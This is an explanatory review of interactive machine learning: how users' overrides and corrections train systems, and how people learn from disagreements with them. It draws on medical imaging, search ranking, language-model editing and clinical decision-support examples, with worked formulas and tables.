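# How People and Interactive Machine Learning Systems Learn From Each Other When People Override Them

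## What happens when a user and a learning system disagree

In interactive machine learning, a user's responses to a system's outputs change what the system does next. Suppose a lung specialist diagnoses fluid around the lung from a chest X-ray, but an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) labels the same X-ray as a partly collapsed lung. The specialist can keep the diagnosis. If the system accepts feedback, it then adds the X-ray to its training data with the specialist's label and learns from the disagreement. Or the specialist can look again, notice a sign they missed the first time, and change the diagnosis.

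Abdel-Karim, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2020) argued in *How and What Can Humans Learn from Being in the Loop?* that neither the user nor the system is likely to learn much when they agree. When they disagree, the user can "overrule and teach the system" or reconsider, and over time may pick up patterns that nobody had taught them.

An override is a person's decision to replace or reject the system's output and act on their own judgement. It becomes a correction only when the system receives it as feedback to learn from. Reconsideration means changing one's answer after seeing that the system gave a different one.

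A user and a learning system sometimes disagree because one has information the other lacks. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and a system that advises against them because of the diabetes. The physician may reply that the patient is in acute pain and that relieving it matters more, which the system had not taken into account. Or the physician may change the prescription because the patient never mentioned the diabetes. In both cases, the physician makes the decision. A viewer who objects to a recommended video has less control, because the software decides what to show and the objection is only one of its inputs.

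### The interactive learning loop

Fails and Olsen's *Interactive machine learning* (2003) presented Crayons, one of the oldest examples of the loop and still the easiest to follow. Crayons let people with no background in machine learning train a program to separate, say, a hand from whatever lay behind it. The user paints a few strokes on the hand and a few on the background. The system trains a classifier on those pixels and labels all the others. If the user sees that the edges of the hand are wrong, they paint more strokes there. The system then retrains and displays a new result, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. *VILOD* (2025), which presents a tool for labelling objects in pictures, describes the cycle in almost the same terms.

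*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), an early survey of the field, names three properties that set these updates apart. They are rapid (the model changes at once), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (no single response changes it drastically). The survey contrasts them with the work of machine learning specialists who were sorting protein structures into families for biochemists. When the biochemists objected at a meeting that two proteins did not belong together, the specialists would adjust the settings, recompute everything and call another meeting. Frustrated, the specialists eventually built a version that let people go through many alternative groupings in one sitting.

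Speed matters because it lets users see the effect of their input. Most people who tried Crayons reported that they were looking for the parts of the image the classifier had got wrong, so its errors shaped what they taught it next. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, call the process co-adaptive, meaning that user and model each change the other's behaviour through an interface and a growing body of data. They also warn that users are inconsistent, that their idea of what they are teaching can drift, and that they tend to blame the system for the results of their own poor teaching. Even skipping a suggestion is ambiguous. ReGroup, a tool for assembling groups of contacts on a social network, counted each skipped name as evidence against including that person, though people skip names for many reasons.

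Dudley and Kristensson trace the field to Crayons and to work by Ware and colleagues in 2001. Much of the early research treated the person as a source of labels, or an "oracle", and Amershi and colleagues collected evidence against that view. In one study, people teaching a robot found its constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. Their survey also includes an early case of a person learning from a system. A professional cellist, training a program to recognise her bowing gestures, discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. The program made her inconsistency visible but had no standard of good bowing. This is one musician's experience, with no later test of her playing. Researchers still study the kind of interaction Crayons used. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) reviews systems in which the software proposes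 a view of an image and a person chooses where to mark it.

A fixed decision aid does not learn from the people who override it. However often a doctor overrides its output for an X-ray, it will give the same output for that X-ray again. Most medical AI has been of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in a 2019 discussion paper that the learning-based medical software it had cleared so far was typically "locked" before sale, and Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in December 2024 that this was still true of devices on the market. Carvalho and colleagues (2025) counted 1,016 AI devices that the agency had authorised by the end of 2024, of which 15 had a pre-approved plan for later changes. Such a plan does not have to involve learning from the doctors who use the device.

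Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that interactive machine learning is the only kind of decision system with a real learning loop, and that it is nowhere near deployment where the consequences are serious. Shopping and music recommenders have learned from their users' corrections for years, but a bad recommendation does little harm. In a middle case, a company stores its staff's overrides and retrains the system on them months later. The practical test is whether the override ever reaches the training data. If it doesn't, a study of people overruling an algorithm can show what happens to the people, but not whether they improve the algorithm.

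### The contradiction matrix

Abdel-Karim and colleagues proposed a contradiction matrix to work out who should learn from a given case. It counts cases by whether the person and the system were each correct. They adapted it from the confusion matrix, a standard table of a classifier's right and wrong answers, and used it in a small experiment with a lung specialist.

| | Person correct | Person incorrect |
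|---|---|---|
| **System correct** | Both right: little for either to learn | Only the system right: the person should learn |
| **System incorrect** | Only the person right: the system should learn, through a correction | Both wrong: neither has the right answer to give |

The matrix shows how much a person and a system could learn from each other, which overall accuracy does not. Imagine a doctor who is right on 75 of 100 X-rays and a system that is right on 80. If the system is right on all 75 that the doctor gets right, the doctor has five cases to learn from, the system has none, and both are wrong on the other 20. If instead they are both right on only 55, the doctor alone is right on 20 and the system alone on 25, so each can learn from the other, and together they would make no mistakes if they settled every disagreement correctly.

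In the bottom right cell, where the user and the system are both wrong, the outcome depends on how many answers are possible. If there are only two, the user and the system must agree, so no disagreement prompts a second look. With more answers, such as the eight possible diagnoses in the X-ray experiment, they can be wrong in different ways and disagree. If either then adopts the other's answer, it replaces one error with another.

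The right party doesn't always prevail in the other cells either. A doctor can abandon a correct judgment because the system disagrees, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A doctor can also wrongly overrule the system and, if it learns from the override, teach it the mistake. The matrix therefore shows where people and systems could learn from each other, but they may well miss the chance, and a disagreement can leave either side worse off.

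### Outcome feedback

Researchers can fill in the matrix because they chose cases with known answers, but a person using the system at work sees only that the two answers differ. To judge which is right, they can rely on their own confidence, their memory of earlier cases, and perhaps a probability on the screen. Outcome feedback, which is information that arrives after the decision and shows which answer was right, would settle the disagreement.

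*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports on breast cancer screening of 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI program each read every mammogram independently. If at least one of them flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion on whether to recall the woman for further tests. The AI program alone flagged 1,886 mammograms. After discussion, 86 of those women were recalled, 19 of whom had cancer, and the program was overruled on the other 1,800. Of the 1,858 women whose mammograms only one radiologist flagged, 263 were recalled, and nine had cancer.

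The 86 were presumably the most suspicious of the program's flags, so their cancer rate can't be used to estimate the rate among the 1,800. The figures therefore don't quite show that the radiologists trusted each other too much and the program too little. Evidence about the 1,800 has to come from cancers that appear later. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reported that this analysis would have to wait until the follow-up period had passed. In another screening trial, described in ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the follow-up took two years. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022), a study of pairs of human readers without AI, found higher odds of later cancer among women who were dismissed after the readers disagreed than among women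 whom both readers had cleared.

This feedback is lopsided as well as late. Doctors test the women they recall, so they soon find out about the program's false alarms. They test few of the women they send home, so they rarely find out when an alarm they dismissed was correct. The same gap affects a system that learns from overrides. A correction entered at the moment of the override records the doctor's opinion, so training on it makes the system agree with the doctor more often, which improves the system only to the extent that the doctor was right.

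*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the most relevant conditions, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time until the last question. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run answered only 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so participants had little knowledge to help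 them spot a bad argument. Specialists may do better, but people often consult an assistant because they are unsure, and few learn the correct answer soon afterwards.

### Three things that can change in the person

Someone who reconsiders may have changed in quite different ways, and studies often measure one change and draw conclusions about another.

The simplest measure is whether the person changes their decision. Researchers record the person's first answer, show the system's advice, and record the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calculates two scores from these records. Relative AI-reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the advice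 was wrong. These two sets of cases correspond to the two teaching cells of the contradiction matrix. Researchers need both scores because someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI-reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

A change in a person's mental model, their working beliefs about how a system behaves and when it errs, is harder to observe. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list the ways researchers try to identify mental models: interviews, asking people to think aloud or to teach back how the system works, comprehension scales, drawings, and tests in which people predict what the system will do. The methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

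Watching people's choices avoids some of this trouble. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people machine translations of spoken French. For each sentence, participants either accepted the translation or spent points to replace it with a professional one. They earned points if a question-answering program could then answer a question about the passage. The best strategy was to replace only the sentence whose error would spoil the answer, which requires a sense of where the translator fails. Over 16 passages, scores rose among people with fluent or intermediate French, while people with only basic French replaced more and more sentences without choosing them better. Part of the gain may reflect growing skill at the points game. Highlighting likely errors made participants' choices more accurate, but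 it also encouraged them to rely on the highlights and held back their own understanding of the translator.

Lasting learning is improvement that remains when the person later works without the system. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes measuring it as delayed unaided judgement, which means judgement on new cases, months after practice, without the assistant. Trattner's example is a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, backed only by a trial in trained athletes. One person may remember the verdict on that drink, while another learns to ask whether a study covered the people the claim is about, a habit that works on any topic. For the lung specialist, the equivalent test would be a fresh set of X-rays months later with the classifier switched off. The results would be compared with those of colleagues who had practised without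 the classifier, since practice alone also improves people. Performance with the system present is a poor measure of lasting learning. Trattner cites an experiment in which management consultants did data-science tasks better while they had the AI model GPT-4, but afterwards, without it, knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

Researchers use formal models to work out when correcting the system or reconsidering one's own judgment should help. Experiments measure the system, the person, or occasionally both together. Workplace records, product logs, interviews and surveys show what people do in their own disagreements with these systems, though it is usually much less certain who was right.

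## How a system learns from a correction

A lung specialist who disagrees with a classifier can correct it in several ways. They can enter their own diagnosis (a new label), choose a better one from the system's suggestions (a preferred alternative), mark a part of the X-ray that the classifier should not have used (an edited explanation), or write a fact or rule for the system to store. Each kind of correction allows a different update, based on different assumptions about the person making it.

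The simplest form of correction is a new label, which is what Crayons uses. The method treats the label as the right answer, so it suits tasks where a person can give the complete answer in a word or a stroke. It works much less well for a ranked list of search results or a two-page letter, because people usually improve what is in front of them until it is good enough, and hardly anyone would go on to produce the best possible version just to teach the software.

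### Learning from a preferred alternative

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presents a method that learns from such partial improvements. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks B and D, the user would apparently have preferred the order B, D, A, C. Coactive learning can learn from this order even though it may be far from the best one and the clicks don't show how much better it is than the original.

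The system describes each option by a list of numbers, its features, and keeps one weight for each feature. To score an option, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. It then shows the option with the highest score. If the user picks a different one, the system applies a single rule:

new weights = old weights + features of the user's choice − features of the system's choice

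A search engine might score pages on two features, how closely a page matches the query and how recent it is. It starts with weights (1, 0), so it ignores recency. Page A has features (0.9, 0.2) and page B has (0.6, 0.8), so the engine puts A first. The user picks B. The engine then adds B's features to its weights and subtracts A's, which gives (1 + 0.6 − 0.9, 0 + 0.8 − 0.2), or (0.7, 0.6). B now scores 0.90 and A scores 0.75.

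| Page | Features | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0.7, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The correction did not involve pages C and D, but it changed their order too. This effect on other pages is why the update counts as learning, and also why a bad correction can do wider harm. Suppose the user cares only about how well a page matches the query and picked B after misreading its title. The update is the same, so the engine now ranks B above A and D above C, and both rankings are wrong for this user. If the engine next shows B and the user picks A, the rule subtracts what it had added and the weights return to (1, 0). Occasional mistakes can therefore cancel out, but a mistake that the user makes every time will not.

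Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the system's performance by its regret, which is how much less the user values the option shown than the best one available, averaged over all rounds. To say anything about regret they need an assumption about the user. They suppose that the user's choice closes at least some fraction α of the gap between what the system showed and the best option. When a choice falls short of that, they call the shortfall slack. In the misreading above, A was already the best page and B was worth 0.3 less to the user, so the slack is 0.3. After T rounds, they prove,

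average regret ≤ (average slack) / α + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

Here R is an upper limit on the length of any option's feature list, treated as a vector, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the user's true weights. Because the system always shows its highest-scoring option, its weight vector grows slowly, reaching a length of at most 2R√T after T rounds. Each correction also changes the dot product of the system's weights and the user's true weights by the value the user gained by choosing something else. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the user's total gain from correcting the system is at most 2R‖w\*‖√T. Under the assumption about α, this limit on the gain implies a limit on regret.

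The second term of the bound halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples, and Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The first term may not shrink. If a user with an α of 0.5 makes the 0.3 mistake in one round out of ten, it stays at 0.06 however long they continue. The bound also assumes that the user's values stay fixed and depend only on features the system can measure. If the user picked B because A was in a language they can't read, and language isn't among the features, the engine will still treat the choice as a preference for recent pages.

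Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the assumption about users on Google searches by 16 students. They moved the pages each student clicked to the top of the list and used five assessors' judgements to compare the new order with the original. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. When they simulated users whose choices did not fit the linear model, regret levelled off above zero, as the bound predicts.

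Consistent bias is harder to deal with. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reported that coactive learning algorithms can become unstable when feedback is noisy and biased, as clicks are when people favour the top results. It proposed showing users slightly altered results to remedy this.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to language models that draft text for people to edit, with the edited text as the preferred alternative. Another language model stood in for the user. On a task of writing positive film reviews, the system kept improving even when about 40% of the preferences favored the worse text. Most of these mistakes were small, however, because the simulation normally produced a wrong preference by choosing the best available text that was still worse than the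 draft. The bound, which the paper also extends to language models, depends on how bad the mistakes are and not on how many there are, so a user who is badly wrong 40% of the time would be a much harder test.

### Edits and comments

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use an edit. A designer can treat the edited text as a new label for the system to imitate. They can treat the edit as a preference for the edited text over the original draft, as coactive learning does. Or they can treat the changes as a penalty and train the system to write drafts that need fewer of them.

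The best training method depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Misra and colleagues simulated two users editing toward the same ideal text: a strong user, who made every change needed, and a weak user, who made only some of the changes each time. On a summarising task, the untrained model's drafts needed about 0.95 changes per word. Imitating the strong user's edits reduced this to 0.54, but imitating the weak user's edits reduced it only to 0.93, because the model was copying half-finished work. Training on pairs lowered the figure to 0.83 with the weak user but raised it to 1.08 with the strong one. Models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves, which may be part of the reason. Combining imitation with pairs gave 0.21 with the strong user and 0.36 with the weak one, far better than either method alone. On an email-writing task, however, pairs alone did better than the combination.

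When a correction is a written comment, the system must also determine how widely to apply it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short explanation and then replies that one fact is wrong, the text is too long, an analogy with a kitchen would help, and they would also like a poem about something else. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model splits such a message into parts and checks whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one. Correcting the fact and shortening the text meet that test, so they change the model's default behaviour. The kitchen analogy fits the request but is optional, so a separate component learns to judge when such a refinement is worth adding. The poem is unrelated to the original request, so asking for it changes neither the default behaviour nor the separate component.

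Li and colleagues tested two models. For one of them, 18% of the parts in real chat logs were requirements, 44% were optional refinements and 38% gave the model nothing reliable to learn. When optional refinements were allowed to change the default behaviour too, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. The loss is small, but it suggests that a system can learn a correction too broadly.

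Li and colleagues also found fully usable feedback in about half of the tasks in the real logs, compared with 97% of the tasks in a benchmark with simulated users. Results from simulated users, including those of Tucker and Misra and their colleagues, may therefore make the methods look better than they are. Working from real conversations, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training on the content of users' comments, and not just on whether users were pleased, helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

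### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

A right answer can also need correcting. Suppose the lung classifier correctly finds fluid around a lung, but relies on a small marker that one hospital's scanner prints on its images. That hospital treats many patients with the condition, so the marker is associated with fluid. In the contradiction matrix, this case falls in the cell where the specialist and the classifier are both right and there is little to learn. If the specialist enters the label "fluid", they strengthen the classifier's reliance on the marker.

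Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed explanatory interactive learning to deal with such cases. In this method, users correct the system's stated reasons as well as its answers. Their program, CAIPI, goes through the following cycle:

1. It picks an unlabelled case that would be informative, typically one it is unsure about, and predicts the label.
2. It highlights the few words or pixels that contributed most to the prediction. To find them, an explanation tool called LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results.
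3. The user checks the prediction and the highlighted parts, and corrects them if necessary.
4. CAIPI turns the correction into new training examples and retrains.

If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label and doesn't have to correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the highlighted parts that should be irrelevant. CAIPI then makes copies of the case in which those parts vary and the label stays the same. For the X-ray, it would replace the marker with random pixels in several copies and label each one "fluid". The marker then no longer helps to predict the label, so the classifier is less likely to use it.

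Teso and Kersting tried this on pictures of clothing in which a small grey patch gave away the right category in training but was random in the test pictures. A neural network with no corrections scored 98% on its training pictures and 48% on the test pictures. With one extra copy of each training picture, its test score rose to 82%, and with five it reached 86%. Its training score fell to 92%, as expected without the shortcut. The researchers already knew where the patches were, so they could correct every picture perfectly without anyone marking the patches by hand. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate corrections to explanations can help, but not how accurate real people's corrections would be.

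The method's effect also depends on the classifier. In another of Teso and Kersting's experiments, two rules fitted every label equally well, so only corrections could show which one was intended. The corrections steered one kind of classifier towards the intended rule but had little effect on another, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few pixels. Another limit is that the user sees only an approximation of the model's reasons. LIME can explain the same prediction differently on different runs, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts that came up most often.

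### Storing a fact

Updates of this sort change a model's parameters, and it is hard to tell afterwards what any one correction did. Memory-based teaching stores the correction in memory and leaves the model unchanged. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes an early example, TeachMe, which answers questions and gives the beliefs behind its answers.

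In one example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of one. The user objects that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe uses this fact but still answers yes, now because magnets attract copper. The user marks that statement as false, and TeachMe correctly answers no. It stores both of the user's facts in its memory, a plain list of sentences. For each new question, TeachMe searches the list for up to five sentences that share words with the question, gives them to the model with the question, and tries to build an argument from each sentence. When the user later asks about a copper pan, the search finds the sentence about magnets and copper, and TeachMe answers correctly on the first attempt.

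Eight people from the researchers' institute each taught TeachMe the answers to five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. On 26 other questions about the same underlying facts, its average score rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 answers, 41 changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. One of the seven was to a question about which animal breathes with gills. The search of TeachMe's memory returned a sentence about animals that navigate by magnetic patterns, and this irrelevant fact changed the answer from salmon to penguins. In a larger test with simulated teaching, the researchers examined 50 wrong answers. In 27 of them, the right fact was in the memory but the search had missed it.

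Anyone can read such a list and delete a bad entry, but a false entry looks just like a true one. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues warn that facts may conflict when users disagree or have different circumstances in mind. The lesson about pennies in their example would make TeachMe wrong in Britain, because British pennies made since 1992 are copper-plated steel and a magnet does pick them up.

### Recording a clinician's override

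None of these methods lets the system find out whether the user was right. In medicine, it may be possible to check, because the patient's health later improves or gets worse. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues at Altitude, April 2026) presents a framework for using this information. The framework is meant for clinics that treat long-term conditions such as heart failure and diabetes, where software makes recommendations about the same patients for months or years.

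For each recommendation, the system would record the patient's condition, the recommendation, which of three possible responses the clinician gave, the action they took, who they were, and how the clinic is paid.

| Response | What the system records | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The recommendation, which is also the action taken | The clinician preferred it to their usual course, though this means little if they accept almost everything |
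| Modify | The recommendation and the changed version, such as a lower dose | The changed version is better, the original was close, and the difference shows which way to move |
| Reject | The rejection and, if possible, what the clinician did instead | The alternative is better; if it is unknown, the comparison is incomplete |

The system links each record to the patient's file so that it can later add outcomes, such as the patient's blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital admission within 90 days. Singh and colleagues would train on the clinicians' choices rather than directly on these outcomes, then test the trained model on cases they had set aside. If the actions the model favours are associated with worse outcomes in those cases, they would reject it and start again.

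No published data yet support the framework. Singh and colleagues based it on their experience with a single working system. They write that validation is under way, and the override rates in their examples are illustrative.

### Why an override is ambiguous

Suppose the system recommends starting a patient on a drug for heart failure, and the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The clinician may know that the patient doesn't take their tablets, which isn't in the file. Or the clinician may have the same information as the system and judge the drug too risky because the patient's potassium is high. They may have no time to explain the drug today, or work in a clinic where a cardiologist has to approve it. Or they may never have prescribed the drug and not feel confident doing so.

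Singh and colleagues argue that each of these reasons calls for a different response. The missing information should lead to a new input, and the judgement about potassium should change the recommendation. A lack of time should change nothing. The system should record the clinic's rule as a rule and offer the inexperienced clinician help, such as a dosing schedule and a list of safety checks. The coactive rule would count all five as the same evidence against the drug and change the weights in the same way.

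Clinicians don't normally say which reason applied, so the system has to estimate it. It can use what they did instead, how they have responded to similar recommendations, and whether experienced colleagues accept the same recommendation. Even then, it may only be able to give a probability for each reason. Acceptances are ambiguous too. In another of the paper's examples, one clinician accepts the drug after checking the patient's test results, while another accepts it because they accept 95% of all recommendations.

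Singh and colleagues worry most about inexperienced clinicians. If 35 of 50 clinicians turn down a good drug because they are unsure how to start it, a simple system will count their refusals as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it, which the paper calls suppression bias. Their remedy is to estimate each clinician's skill in the area on a scale from 0 to 1 and weight each choice by a baseline plus a multiple of that score, so that skilled clinicians' choices count more.

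Whether this saves the drug depends on the numbers. As a rough illustration, the weights can be counted as votes, with a skill of 0.2 for each of the 35 clinicians who refuse and 0.9 for each of the 15 who accept. With a baseline of 0.1 and a multiple of 1, the refusals total 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the drug survives. With a baseline of 0.5 and the same multiple, the refusals outweigh the acceptances by 24.5 to 21.

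The skill estimate is also partly circular. The system rates clinicians as skilled when its model predicts their choices well, and it learned that model from clinicians' choices. A clinician who is right when most colleagues are wrong could therefore get a low score. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the later check against outcomes to expose it.

Habit and error are even harder to separate from good judgement. A doctor may be able to start the drug but refer every such patient because their clinic has always done so. The framework has no category for mistakes, so it would probably treat an experienced doctor's confident mistake as genuine disagreement and give it a high weight. If experienced doctors share a bad habit, the weighting makes the system learn it faster, as Singh and colleagues point out.

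### The outcome of the rejected action

Outcomes can settle some disagreements better than others. When a doctor and a system disagree about a diagnosis, a later test can show which was right, whatever the doctor decided at the time. When they disagree about treatment, the record only shows what followed the doctor's choice. If the system recommends a drug but the doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, and the patient ends up in hospital, the record can't show what would have happened if the patient had started the drug that day.

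Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, classify learning problems by the feedback the system receives. In "expert" problems, it receives the result every option would have had. In "bandit" problems, it receives only the result of the option it chose. In coactive learning, it is shown a better option but no results. When a clinician overrides a recommended treatment and the outcome is recorded, the system receives the clinician's alternative and the result of that alternative, but not the result its own recommendation would have had.

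Comparing patients whose doctors accepted the system's recommendation with patients whose doctors overrode it doesn't reliably show whether the overrides helped, because doctors don't override at random. For example, doctors might accept a recommended drug for 80 mildly ill patients, eight of whom are admitted to hospital, and override it for 20 severely ill patients, six of whom are admitted. The admission rate is 10% after acceptances and 30% after overrides, so the overrides look harmful. But if 40% of the severely ill patients would have been admitted on the drug, the overrides prevented two admissions. The records can't show this because they don't include what would have happened to those patients on the drug.

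Statisticians have methods for comparing patients who were similarly ill to begin with, and Singh and colleagues regard these as essential to their framework. But the methods can adjust only for recorded differences, and doctors often override because of something that isn't in the file.

The gap can also widen as the system learns. Once it stops recommending an action, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, so the system gets no more evidence about whether it was right to stop. Override rates fall, which looks like success. In an example from Singh and colleagues, clinics refer too few patients to cardiologists, so the system learns to suggest referral less often. When the patients who needed a referral get worse, the record shows only that their condition deteriorated. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing some low-ranked recommendations, comparing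 the system's advice with medical guidelines, and tracking the recommendations it has stopped making.

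## Formal models of when both sides improve

A person can make better decisions with a system's help and still teach it poorly. In a made-up example, a person and a system answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. In the contradiction matrix, both are right on 60, only the system on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 10. Working alone, the person would score 70 and the system 80. They disagree on 30 questions, and the person has the final say on each.

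Let b be the number of questions that only the system gets right (20) and c the number that only the person gets right (10). The person gives way to the system on a share h of the first group and a share g of the second. Giving way in the first group fixes an error, and giving way in the second makes one. The person's accuracy therefore rises if

hb > gc

Now suppose the system will learn from the final decisions. Standing firm improves on the system's output when only the person is right, and spoils it when only the system is right. The decisions are therefore better training labels than the system's own outputs only if

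(1 − g)c > (1 − h)b

| How the person settles disagreements | h | g | Final score | Better than the person alone (70)? | Better labels than the system's outputs (80)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With some judgement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 78 | Yes | No |
| With good judgement | 0.75 | 0.1 | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| By tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | Yes | No |
| By always giving way | 1 | 1 | 80 | Yes | No, they are identical |

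The person with some judgement fixes ten errors and makes two new ones, which raises their score from 70 to 78. But they keep their own answer over the system's on ten questions where the system was right and only eight where it was wrong, so their decisions are worse labels than the system's own outputs.

Because the system is more accurate than the person here, even tossing a coin to decide whether to give way helps the person. Teaching the system takes judgement, because with these numbers the person has to stand firm more than twice as often when they are right as when they are wrong. If the person were more accurate, a coin toss would give better labels than the system's outputs but lower the person's own score. In either case, both conditions can hold together only if h is greater than g, meaning the person gives way more readily when the system is right.

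Comparing confidence isn't a safe way to achieve this. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that combine several parties' predictions using only the probability each party states. It proves that any such rule will do worse than the least accurate party in some settings, unless it always follows the same party except when that party is at exactly 50%. To switch between their own answer and the system's without that risk, a person needs other information, such as which kinds of X-ray the system tends to misread.

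### Why better labels may not produce a better system

A score of 84 doesn't show which 16 labels are wrong. Unlike consistent errors, scattered errors tend to cancel out in training, so 16 errors about the same kind of patient may do more harm than 20 scattered ones. The system may also be unable to use a correct label if the doctor's reason for it isn't in its data.

A model's accuracy can also improve while the quality of its labels falls. In an image-recognition experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds, and the model supplied 50% of the labels in one version and 80% in another. The model's bias towards the label "dog" grew in both versions, and it grew faster in the second. Overall accuracy still improved, by 2.4% in the first version and 1.6% in the second, because the model had many more pictures to learn from.

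### Overlapping information

Whether a person defers to the system at the right times depends partly on how much of their evidence the system shares. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models evidence as a pool of separate cues. A doctor estimating how much fluid surrounds a lung might have the X-ray, the patient's breathing and a blood test, while the system has the same X-ray and patterns from thousands of earlier cases. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's cues that the doctor already has.

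Perfectly rational doctors would allow for the overlap between their evidence and the system's, so its advice could never make them worse on average. But in experiments, people tend to treat two sources as independent even when both rely on the same evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. If a doctor suspects fluid because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the system reports fluid because of the same shadow, the doctor may count the shadow twice and become too sure.

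Amin and colleagues work out what this costs. They measure each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the system's, then a person who ignores the overlap has

expected squared error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error they would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for the overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) and the system alone 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). With an overlap of 0.6, and with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, the model gives these errors:

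| System's precision | Person alone | System alone | Person with system, ignoring the overlap | Person with system, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

Amin and colleagues distinguish four regimes. At a precision of 0.2, a person who ignores the overlap does slightly worse with the system than alone (impairment). At 1.0, the two together beat either one alone (complementarity). At 1.5, the system does best by itself (automation). Augmentation is any case in which the person does better with the system's help than alone. It includes both 1.0 and 1.5, although at 1.5 the person would do even better by handing over the decision.

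If less than half of the system's evidence overlaps with the person's, even a weak system helps. Above half, the system does more good than harm only once its precision reaches (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), or 0.4 in the table's example. Above a second overlap threshold, 0.75 in the example, combining the two is never the best choice, and it is better for the person to decide alone until the system outperforms them and then leave the decision to it.

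Low overlap can also make agreement valuable. In another of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If they use independent evidence and both flag the patient, it is 83.1%. Such a case falls in the contradiction matrix's cell for little to learn, even though neither could have been nearly so confident alone.

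The model assumes that the person gives the system's evidence its full weight. The same research group tested this assumption in a follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), using data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the workers gave the AI's information only just over a quarter of its full weight.

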